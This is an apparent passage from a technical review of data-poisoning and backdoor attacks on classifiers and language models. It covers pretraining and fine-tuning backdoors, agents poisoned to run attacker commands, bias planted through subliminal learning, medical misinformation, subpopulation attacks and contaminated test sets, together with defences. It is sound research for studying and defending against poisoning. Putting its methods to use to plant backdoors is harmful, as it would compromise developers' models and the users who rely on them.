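The general theorem has the same form. For the attack success rate to be at least $1-\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough for the number of poisoned examples to be at least of the order of

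$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of classifiers that the developers choose from. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, the family's VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs for which it contains a classifier for every possible labelling. The attacker needs a sufficient number of poisoned examples, and their share of the training set can be as small as you like.

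An attacker may not know which directions the data leave unused, but Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction usually works in a linear problem with many more dimensions than the data occupy. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the attacker doesn't need to see the training data.

### Memorization capacity

To extend the argument beyond linear classifiers, Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity, which measures how many arbitrary exceptions to the true classifier $h^*$ a family $\mathcal{H}$ can accommodate without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. It is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ separate sets of inputs such that, for every choice of one label per set, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier that gives those labels on those sets and agrees with $h^*$ on an ordinary input with probability 1.

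In the example, the stop signs with notes form one such set, so the capacity is at least 1. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d-s$ when the data occupy only $s$ of those dimensions. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if the capacity is at least 1 when counting only sets that a permitted trigger can produce. If this restricted capacity is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success.

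It is zero for some linear problems in which ordinary data fill the whole space. Suppose that $t$ were the brightness of one corner of the picture, which in ordinary pictures takes every value from −1 to 1, independently of $s$. The attacker's trigger sets it to 1. The trigger can then overrule every stop sign, down to $s=-1$, only if $w_2$ is at least as large as $w_1$. But with weights like these, ordinary pictures with a bright or dark corner will get wrong answers too. If $s$ and $t$ are both uniformly distributed, at least a quarter of all ordinary pictures change their label. Such a classifier would fit the clean training examples poorly, and a test set would reveal its errors.

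Filling the space with data doesn't protect more flexible classifiers. Manoj and Blum give the example of classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that can switch their answer more often than the task requires. These classifiers have spare capacity even when the data cover the whole interval evenly.

The theorems explain why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share, but not how small that number is in practice. They assume training fits every example perfectly, and the VC dimension of a large network is so big that the bound would require far more than Chen and colleagues' 50 examples.

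### Choosing a trigger

Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction, so a trigger's effect depends on its direction relative to the data. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derive bounds on a poisoned model's errors that depend on the share of poisoned data, the direction and size of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. For a trigger of a given size, the best direction for the attacker is the one in which clean data thin out fastest. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, as in the example with the notes, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can work.

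Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a model in which clean data vary in every direction, so this variation can hide a small trigger. They find that poisoning a share $\pi$ of one class changes accuracy on clean data only by order $\pi^2$, because, to first order, the errors it adds in one class cancel those it removes in the other.

They also calculate how strong the trigger must be. For a linear classifier, the strength needed for a given success rate is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much of the training data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, the strength is proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$, and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. In experiments with networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, the attacker had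 the same advantage when the features could change during training.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed to attack language models. It fits that finding only loosely, because in their model a trigger of fixed strength stops working once the poisoned share of the data is small enough. Attacks therefore get harder as datasets grow, though slowly.

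### The 250-document experiment

The evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data for language models comes mainly from 72 models that Souly and colleagues pretrained from scratch. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, normally on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran each combination with three random seeds.

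A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To test this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so it is very high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50.

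The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's when it was trained on its normal amount of text.

In a second experiment, the researchers continued pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, with a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model then takes fewer separate training steps on them. On seven standard benchmarks, one of the backdoored models scored within a percentage point of its clean counterpart.

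### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Whether the total was 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

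The number of poisoned examples needed did depend on how the model was trained. On 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of 16 raised the number from 20 to 90. A hundredfold increase in clean data changed it less.

Clean accuracy again does not reveal the attack. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters whose clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% at every number of poisoned examples tried. With 15 poisoned examples, someone who knew the trigger could already detect the attack, and with 50 the attack nearly always worked.

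### Fading under clean training

When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoors weakened at different speeds. Attack success fell slowly, in one case roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In that case, near-trigger accuracy, which the poisoning had lowered somewhat, soon recovered to nearly 100%. The clean training removed the accidental responses to similar triggers much faster than the response to the real one.

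In fine-tuning, putting all the poisoned examples first and 100,000 clean ones after them brought attack success down to almost zero.

Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This test favoured the defender because the examples directly contradicted what the attacker had taught. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may not have such examples.

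### Beyond gibberish

Gibberish was a convenient choice for the main experiment because it is easy to measure during pretraining. But producing gibberish is one of the simplest things a backdoor could do, and an attacker would usually want something more specific. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor created with 250 poisoned documents survives the full process that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

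In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker when the trigger appeared.

With one kind of trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With another kind of trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5% of requests. The poisoned models almost never ran the command without the trigger, and their average score on general benchmarks was within one point of the clean models' at every size.

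A backdoor planted in pretraining can therefore survive extensive clean training and do something harmful. However, Hu and colleagues used far more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues. A share of 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain about 420,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, the largest model still ran the command some of the time. All their models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the amount of poisoned text needed stays constant as datasets grow.

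### How constant the number is

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a more direct test, with 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model secretly call a software tool. Each run used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones, and counted as a success if the attack worked at least 90% of the time.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the training set. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with their share of the training set. Near the threshold, whether the backdoor worked depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not show which runs had succeeded. These results support the number mattering more than the share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold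 in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

But 1,000 examples is more than ten times what GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn to switch to German. The number of examples needed seems to be nearly constant only for a given behaviour, trigger and training procedure. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes triggers made of several strings that must all be present. With nine strings, the model failed to learn the backdoor from 10,000 examples in some runs, and with ten, it failed in most. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody could find by chance may need more poisoned examples.

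### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data made little difference to the attacker in these experiments, but in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data makes the attack work. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, which contained no German. This relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait.

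The copy never answered in German when trained on the 5,000 lists alone. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

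The effect also occurs in image classifiers. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small network on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled "7", together with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network almost always classified new pictures of 0 to 4 with the patch as 7, but it did so for only 9.8% of patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the attacker had not poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the rate for 5, 6, 8 and 9 to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network classified at most 0.3% of test digits as 7.

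The likely reason is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear what the label depends on. Every poisoned 0 to 4 has both the shape of a low digit and a patch, and either could explain the label "7". Clean low digits rule out the shape as the explanation. Similarly, the clean number lists show that requests for numbers should be answered in German only when Michael asks.

Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model with one feature for the task and one for the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the strength of the trait when the trigger is present, as a fraction of its full strength, is

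$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists using the task feature and the trigger feature, and $c$ is much larger because a name is a small part of the prompt. With illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With only 500 poisoned examples, $L$ can't exceed 25% however much clean data the developers add. Since the constants weren't measured, these results show only the general pattern.

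The experimental results had the same general shape. In a training set of fixed size, German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all or none were. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the trait. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers eliminated the effect, as the formula predicts for $q=0$.

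So a developer who checks a supplier's data by fine-tuning a model on that data alone may find no backdoor, and then create one by mixing in similar clean data. It is unclear how common such cases are. Apart from the digits, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, on poisoned data they made themselves. One of the two also learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, which the regression model can't explain.

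## Changing predictions for one group or subject

A backdoor is useful only to an attacker who can add the trigger to the model's inputs. An attacker who can't may still want the model to fail on a whole category of people or things, such as loan applications from one town. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that concentrates errors on a group that occurs in ordinary data, so nobody has to modify the model's inputs.

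### Damage inside and outside the group

Let $G$ be the group, and $f_c$ and $f_p$ the clean and poisoned models as before. The damage inside the group is the increase in its error rate:

$$D_{\text{in}}=\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y\mid x\in G]-\Pr[f_c(x)\neq y\mid x\in G]$$

The damage outside, $D_{\text{out}}$, is the same difference for inputs that are not in $G$. The attacker wants $D_{\text{in}}$ to be large and $D_{\text{out}}$ to be close to zero. If the group makes up a share $g$ of ordinary inputs, overall accuracy falls by

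$$g\,D_{\text{in}}+(1-g)\,D_{\text{out}}$$

This attack falls between an attack on one target, where $G$ is a single input, and an attack on overall accuracy, where $G$ contains every input. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes the attacker as targeting a distribution instead of isolated points. The poisoned examples therefore have to change predictions for members of the group that the attacker has never seen, and Jagielski and colleagues measure the damage on held-out test inputs.

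The attacker can add training examples but can't see or change the existing ones. The attacker also has a separate dataset from the same distribution and enough computing power to train a similar model.

### Choosing the group and poisoning it

An attacker can choose a group by its recorded attributes, a method called FeatureMatch. In census data, for example, the group might be everyone with a certain combination of education, race and gender. Only the attacker needs these annotations. FeatureMatch also worked on photographs of faces, with groups defined by race and age, although the model received only the pixels.

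ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on their own data, computes each example's features, and uses a standard algorithm to group examples with similar features into clusters, usually 100. In a test on CIFAR-10, clustering by the network's last layer gave average damage of 32.7 percentage points in the five worst-hit groups, compared with 18.7 points for clustering by raw pixels. This makes sense because the damage stays inside a group only if the model can distinguish the group's members from other examples.

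The attacker then takes members of the group from their own data, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set. The budget is a multiple $\alpha$ of the group's size, so $\alpha=1$ means one poisoned example for each genuine member. A careful check of the labels would expose the attack, since it isn't a clean-label one, but the inputs are unaltered and the poisoned examples are a small part of the dataset.

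The attack works because the poisoned examples make up a large part of the group's training data. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* considers learners that decide each group's label only from that group's examples, so clean data about other groups can't help them. If $n$ training examples fall into $k$ groups, the paper proves that at most $n/k$ poisoned examples are enough to change the learned model more often than not, because the smallest group has at most $n/k$ members. Real neural networks don't learn exactly this way, and in experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two poisoned examples for each genuine one.

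### How much damage the attack does

The table shows results for ClusterMatch with $\alpha=1$. The tasks are classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, telling men from women in photographs of faces, telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and predicting from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. For the first three, the developers fine-tune every layer of a pretrained network. Damage is in percentage points.

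| Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Damage in the worst-hit group | Average damage in the five worst-hit groups | Average damage outside those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3 | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Faces | 96.3 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews | 91.3 | 20.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Census income | 83.7 | 37.5 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

The most damaging CIFAR-10 result used only 126 poisoned pictures, or 0.5% of the training set. However, Jagielski and colleagues picked out the worst-hit groups after measuring the damage, so an attacker who has to choose a group beforehand may do less well. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) used stronger attacks on the same census data and also found large differences between groups. The attack on CIFAR-10 was less effective when the attacker clustered the data with a different type of network from the developers',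 with damage of only about 16 points in the worst-hit groups.

FeatureMatch usually did less damage, but its results are easier to interpret. With $\alpha=2$, the census model's accuracy on Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

Accuracy outside the group falls by only 1.3 points, but nearly all inputs are outside the group. The five worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups averaged about 0.7% of the data. By the formula above, an attack on one of them lowers overall accuracy by about $0.007\times61.6+0.993\times1.3\approx1.7$ points, three quarters of which comes from outside the group. The standard error on 10,000 test pictures is 0.34 points, so developers who knew what a clean model would score could have noticed this attack from the overall score alone, but they could not have told which group it had harmed.

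### Testing each group separately

A better attack would do no damage outside the group. Suppose a clean model is 90% accurate, both overall and on a group that makes up 1% of 10,000 test inputs. Poisoning cuts accuracy on the group to 40% and changes nothing else. The poisoned model makes 50 more mistakes, so overall accuracy falls to 89.5%. The standard error is 0.3 points, so a drop of half a point could easily be chance. Overall accuracy can't fall by more than the share of test inputs affected, so even getting the whole group wrong would lower it by at most one point.

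On the group's 100 test examples, though, accuracy falls by 50 points, from 90% to 40%. The standard error of a 90% score on 100 examples is 3 points, so the drop is nearly 17 standard errors. Developers can notice the problem without a clean model for comparison, because the model is still 90% accurate on everything else. Unlike with a single target or a backdoor, the test set already contains examples that reveal the attack, so developers only have to score those 100 separately.

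Jagielski and colleagues suggest using a diverse, carefully annotated validation set to detect these attacks, but point out that developers would also need to know which groups someone might attack. If the attacker found a group by clustering, it may not match any attribute that the developers have recorded. The developers could cluster their own test data, but their clusters might cut across the attacker's and dilute the measured effect.

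The developers could also test many more groups, but this would produce more false alarms. If a clean model is 90% accurate on every group, about 2% of groups with 100 test examples will score below 84% by chance. The developers would get about two false alarms from 100 groups, and about 200 from 10,000 overlapping groups, such as all combinations of a few attributes. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% with 10,000 groups, they would have to flag only scores of 74% or lower. They would still catch the attack in the example, because 40% is far below that threshold.

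A drop in accuracy is much harder to detect in a small group. With ten test examples per group and the same limit on false alarms, the developers could flag a group only if the model got at least eight of the ten wrong. A model whose accuracy on the group had fallen to 40% would get that many wrong only about 17% of the time. The test set may contain no examples from the rarest groups. When Jagielski and colleagues divided the data into 400 clusters instead of 100, some clusters had no test examples.

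Even without tampering, models are more accurate on some groups than on others. A low score for one group is worth investigating whatever its cause, but it doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data.

Removing suspicious training examples is not a reliable alternative. One method, TRIM, repeatedly discards the examples with the highest loss and retrains. If the poisoned examples already determine the model's answer for a group, the genuine ones have higher loss, so TRIM discards them instead. On faces with $\alpha=2$, in a network where only the last layer was retrained, TRIM reduced the damage in one group from 48 points to 0, but increased it in another from 24 to 26. TRIM had the advantage of being given the exact number of poisoned examples.

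### False medical articles in pretraining data

For a language model, the equivalent of a group is a subject, such as vaccines. The test set is usually a collection of benchmarks, and that subject may hardly appear in them.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced a small part of the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with medical misinformation. They pretrained models on the altered text and had people check the models' writing on the attacked subjects. The smallest replacement that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the training tokens, in a model with 4 billion parameters trained on about 105 billion tokens. The attack used no trigger, so any user who asked about an attacked subject could get a harmful answer.

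This amount of poisoned data had a modest effect. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as reporting that 2,000 false articles about vaccines had increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, and that poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles hadn't covered.

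The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on two general language benchmarks and five medical ones, with between 265 and 4,183 questions each. A score near 50% on 265 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Even on the largest medical benchmark, if 1% of the questions were about vaccines and poisoning made the model get another 5% of those wrong, the model would make only two more mistakes. The models were also small by current standards and probably scored little better than guessing on medical exam questions. If so, poisoning could not have lowered their scores much.

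Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning a much larger model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. Their estimate assumes that misinformation has to make up the same share of the larger dataset. Fewer articles might be enough, since 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. But unlike a rare trigger, vaccines come up often in clean text, and a larger dataset contains more correct information about them.

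*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* found that none of the usual remedies significantly reduced the harmful answers. It tested instructions to follow the best medical evidence, extra context from published abstracts, and fine-tuning on about 16,000 medical questions and answers. Checking the model's output worked better. A program extracts medical claims from each passage, such as "this drug treats that disease", and looks them up in a database of about 416,000 known relationships. It flags the passage if any claim is missing from the database. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, although about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. Developers don't have to guess which medical subject the attacker chose, but their database must cover it.

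*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide for clinicians, cites this research when advising that benchmark performance can't be the main evidence that a model is safe. It recommends checking the model's answers against biomedical knowledge bases as well.

### Poisoned fine-tuning and its benchmark scores

Fine-tuning can have a much larger effect on a model's answers about one subject. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on summaries of 1,000 hospital patients' notes, paired with either ordinary or harmful advice. They tested the models on 200 other patients. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, recommended a COVID-19 vaccine to 99.50% of patients after clean fine-tuning and to 20.40% after poisoned fine-tuning. In a second task, the share of patients for whom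 it suggested a dangerous drug combination rose from 0.50% to 60.20%.

These models were fine-tuned only on poisoned examples. An attacker could do this by fine-tuning a model and distributing it to others. The setup is less realistic for an attacker who can slip only a few examples into a developer's data, and Yang and colleagues found that the effect grew with the share of poisoned examples.

They conclude that the poisoning caused negligible differences on medical benchmarks. Their results only partly support this. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent after clean fine-tuning, followed by its accuracy after poisoned fine-tuning. The number in brackets is the drop divided by its standard error, calculated as if the two scores were independent. A negative number means the poisoned model did better.

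| Subject of the poisoning | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 81.93 → 78.87 (1.9) | 73.58 → 69.88 (3.7) | 64.30 → 62.30 (0.9) |
| Drugs | 80.83 → 80.20 (0.4) | 73.06 → 71.72 (1.4) | 67.70 → 61.20 (3.1) |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.20 → 81.46 (−0.8) | 72.36 → 72.70 (−0.4) | 61.60 → 64.30 (−1.3) |

Two of the nine drops are larger than three standard errors, too large to attribute easily to the choice of questions. Both models answered the same questions, so Miller's question-by-question comparison would probably make the drops even clearer.

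Differences in fine-tuning add noise on top of sampling error, so two models can score differently without any poisoning. The three clean models, each fine-tuned for a different task, ranged from 61.60% to 67.70% on PubMedQA. The 6.5-point drop on that test is barely larger than this range and may have little to do with poisoning. On MedMCQA, the clean models all scored between 72.36% and 73.58%, so the vaccine model's 69.88% looks like a real loss.

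A developer with a clean model to compare against might therefore have noticed that something was wrong with the vaccine model. But the 3.7-point loss on a broad medical exam would not have shown that the model advised most patients against a vaccine, which would have been obvious from asking it about vaccines for 20 patients.

### Bias carried by harmless-looking text

In the medical attacks, the poisoned text was about the same subject as the answers it changed. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, changed a model's answers about a social group with text that never mentions the group. The attack relies on subliminal learning, the effect through which a model learned to answer in German from lists of numbers. Cho and colleagues weakened one model's safety training, gave it a stereotype as an instruction, and had it write stories or computer code. They removed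 every text that referred to the group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned an ordinary model on the rest, using at most 3,700 stories for each stereotype.

To measure the bias, they used questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people committed a crime. The correct answer is always "unknown". If the model gives $n_s$ answers that fit the stereotype and $n_a$ that go against it, its bias score is

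$$100\times\frac{n_s-n_a}{n_s+n_a}\times(1-\text{accuracy})$$

A model scores zero if it always answers "unknown" or if its errors go equally in both directions. After fine-tuning on stories, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score for bias against Muslims rose from 2.4 to 48.8. Across four stereotypes, the scores of the three main models tested rose by an average of between 16 and 25 points. These figures are from the point in training when each bias was strongest. The effect was mostly specific to the chosen group. Halfway through training, the Llama model's score had risen by 31.7 points for Muslims and fallen by an average of 3.0 points for other religious groups.

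The attack was weaker with code than with stories, and mathematical text had no meaningful effect. The attack's strength also depended on which model wrote the stories. The average increase for Mistral-7B, another open model, was 19.3 points with stories from its own model family but 6.6 with stories from Llama.

Cho and colleagues report that general abilities hardly changed, with differences of at most 0.12 "percentage points" on three benchmarks. The unit is probably wrong. The benchmarks have between about 500 and 1,300 questions, so one answer changes the score by at least 0.07 points, and many of the reported changes are smaller than that. If the numbers are fractions, the Llama model lost 12 percentage points on a science benchmark and 9 on school mathematics, which an ordinary test would easily detect.

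Reading the training texts wouldn't have revealed the attack. Two automatic safety filters flagged some of them, mostly for things like violence in horror stories, but none for the stereotype. Cho and colleagues had more success with a statistical check. For each training text $r_i$, written in reply to a request $p_i$, they calculate how much more probable a model considers the text after being given a suspected stereotype $s$:

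$$w_i=\log p_\theta(r_i\mid p_i,s)-\log p_\theta(r_i\mid p_i)$$

They average this over the dataset and repeat the calculation with 20 neutral sentences of the same form, for example about volcanoes and glaciers. They flag the dataset if the average for the stereotype is more than three standard deviations above the mean for the neutral sentences. The check caught 15 of 24 biased datasets and flagged none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the stereotype about men and leadership. It also needs a model from the same family as the one that wrote the data, because other models produced false alarms. Developers must supply the stereotype, so they again have to guess which group the attacker chose.

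## When poisoned data also reach the validation and test sets

Researchers who measure poisoning usually split the data first and then poison only the training part. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) describes holding out a test set, poisoning the rest, and scoring the model on the untouched part. This makes sense in an experiment because it isolates the effect of the poisoning. But when a team scrapes pictures from the web and then splits them at random, the attacker has already poisoned the collection before the split, so the validation and test sets will contain about the same share of poisoned examples as the training set.

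In their review of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) define data poisoning to include poisoned examples in the validation and test sets. They call the hardest case "embedded" poisoning, where developers can't assume the data were ever clean and have no timestamps or records of origin to identify a clean part. Any data the developers hold out may then contain the backdoor pattern too. An attacker might also poison held-out data deliberately, to distort the developers' estimate of accuracy.

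### A test set that rewards the backdoor

Suppose a team collects 60,000 labelled pictures. An attacker has added a trigger to 600 of them and labelled them all $y^*$, although none belongs to that class. If the team draws 10,000 pictures at random for testing, the test set will contain about 100 poisoned pictures, with a standard deviation of about nine.

If a backdoored model and a model without the backdoor are both 95% accurate on clean pictures, each gets 9,405 of the 9,900 clean test pictures right. The backdoored model also gives the 100 poisoned pictures their wrong labels, which the test counts as correct, so it scores 95.05%. The other model classifies those 100 pictures correctly despite the trigger, which the test counts as mistakes, so it scores 94.05%.

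More generally, if a share $\pi$ of the test set is poisoned, a model with clean accuracy $a$ and attack success rate $s$ has an expected score of

$$(1-\pi)\,a+\pi s$$

A model with no backdoor ($s=0$) can beat one with a perfect backdoor ($s=1$) only if its clean accuracy is higher by more than $\pi/(1-\pi)$, or 1.01 percentage points in this example. Backdoors rarely reduce clean accuracy by that much relative to the share of data poisoned. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, with 20% of the training data poisoned. If 20% of their test set had also been poisoned, the model with no backdoor would have needed a lead of more than 25 points.

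The backdoored model's advantage depends on the attacker's share of the data. With 600 poisoned pictures, the advantage is one point, about four times the standard error of the difference between two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks' scores (0.24 points), so the backdoored model would nearly always score higher. With 60 poisoned pictures, the advantage is 0.1 points, and the backdoored model would score higher in about two comparisons out of three. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions would have no visible effect on the score.

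A contaminated test set contains the trigger, so the team could find it by inspecting a model's errors, which a clean test set wouldn't allow. The model that ignores the trigger makes 595 apparent mistakes, and 100 of them are on pictures with the same mark and the same label, which anyone who looked through them would probably notice. The backdoored model makes 495 mistakes, none of them on a poisoned picture, so the team would find the trigger only by inspecting the errors of the model it is about to reject.

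### Other attacks in a contaminated test set

An attack on a group puts wrong labels on ordinary members of that group. Say the collection contains 600 correctly labelled stop signs and the attacker has added 600 more labelled as speed limits. About 100 of each land in the test set. Suppose a model gives the right label to a share $q$ of stop signs and the attacker's label to the rest. If there are $\alpha$ poisoned stop signs for each genuine one, the model agrees with the test labels on a share

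$$\frac{q+\alpha(1-q)}{1+\alpha}$$

of them. With $\alpha=1$ this is one half for every value of $q$. A model that reads 90% of stop signs correctly gets the same score as one that reads 40% correctly, although a clean test set would put them 50 points apart. With $\alpha=2$ the better model scores 37% and the worse one 53%. Scoring the group separately may still alert the team, since even a good model appears to do badly on stop signs, but it no longer shows which model to trust.

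Clean-label examples affect the test score much less. If the 600 pictures with the trigger really belong to class $y^*$, the backdoored model gets all 100 in the test set right and a model without the backdoor gets about 95 right, a difference of 0.05 points. An attack on a single target may use only one poisoned picture, which can change the score by 0.01 points at most. The random split can also defeat such an attack, because the picture has a one-in-six chance of going into the test set, where it has no influence on training.

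### Choosing models with poisoned validation data

A validation set from the same collection has the same bias, and developers consult it far more often than the test set. A setting that keeps the network from learning the trigger lowers the validation score. Early stopping can also fail, because learning the trigger raises the validation score and so encourages developers to keep training.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy on both kinds of validation set. They trained networks on a poisoned dataset, then retrained them on a smaller clean one to weaken the backdoor. About 2% of the pictures in their poisoned flower dataset and about 1% in their poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset carried the trigger and a wrong label. The table gives their results for a black-square trigger, in percent, before and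 after the clean retraining.

| Network and data | Attack success | Accuracy, poisoned validation set | Accuracy, clean validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, flowers | 75 → 8 | 89 → 86 | 88 → 89 |
| NasNet, flowers | 65 → 18 | 87 → 86 | 87 → 87 |
| NasNet-Mobile, flowers | 33 → 5 | 81 → 80 | 83 → 81 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 74 → 4 | 73 → 74 | 74 → 74 |
| NasNet, CIFAR-10 | 74 → 9 | 93 → 91 | 93 → 93 |
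| NasNet-Mobile, CIFAR-10 | 67 → 5 | 86 → 85 | 87 → 86 |

Five of the six networks scored worse on poisoned validation data when they lost the backdoor, but only two scored worse on clean data. The formula predicts a difference in this direction, but the evidence is weak. The predicted effect is about 1.3 points for the first row and 0.7 for CIFAR-10, the published figures are rounded to whole points, and the clean validation sets for flowers had only about 160 pictures each. Truong and colleagues describe accuracy as unaffected, and they didn't test which model a developer would choose.

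An attacker can also leave the training set alone and poison only the validation set. Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *Moshi Moshi?*, introduced such an attack. Every candidate model is then an honest product of clean data, and the attacker influences only which one the developers pick. The attacker first chooses a property $m$ to maximise, such as slowness or error on clean data, and gives each of the $K$ candidates a weight:

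$$\alpha_c=\frac{m_{\max}-m_c}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}}$$

The attacker gives weight 0 to the candidate model they like best and weight 1 to the one they like least. They then train a network to generate validation examples that resemble real ones but make $\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \alpha_c L_c$ large, where $K$ is the number of candidates, $\alpha_c$ is the weight of candidate $c$, and $L_c$ is its loss on the generated examples. This raises the loss of every candidate except the attacker's favourite.

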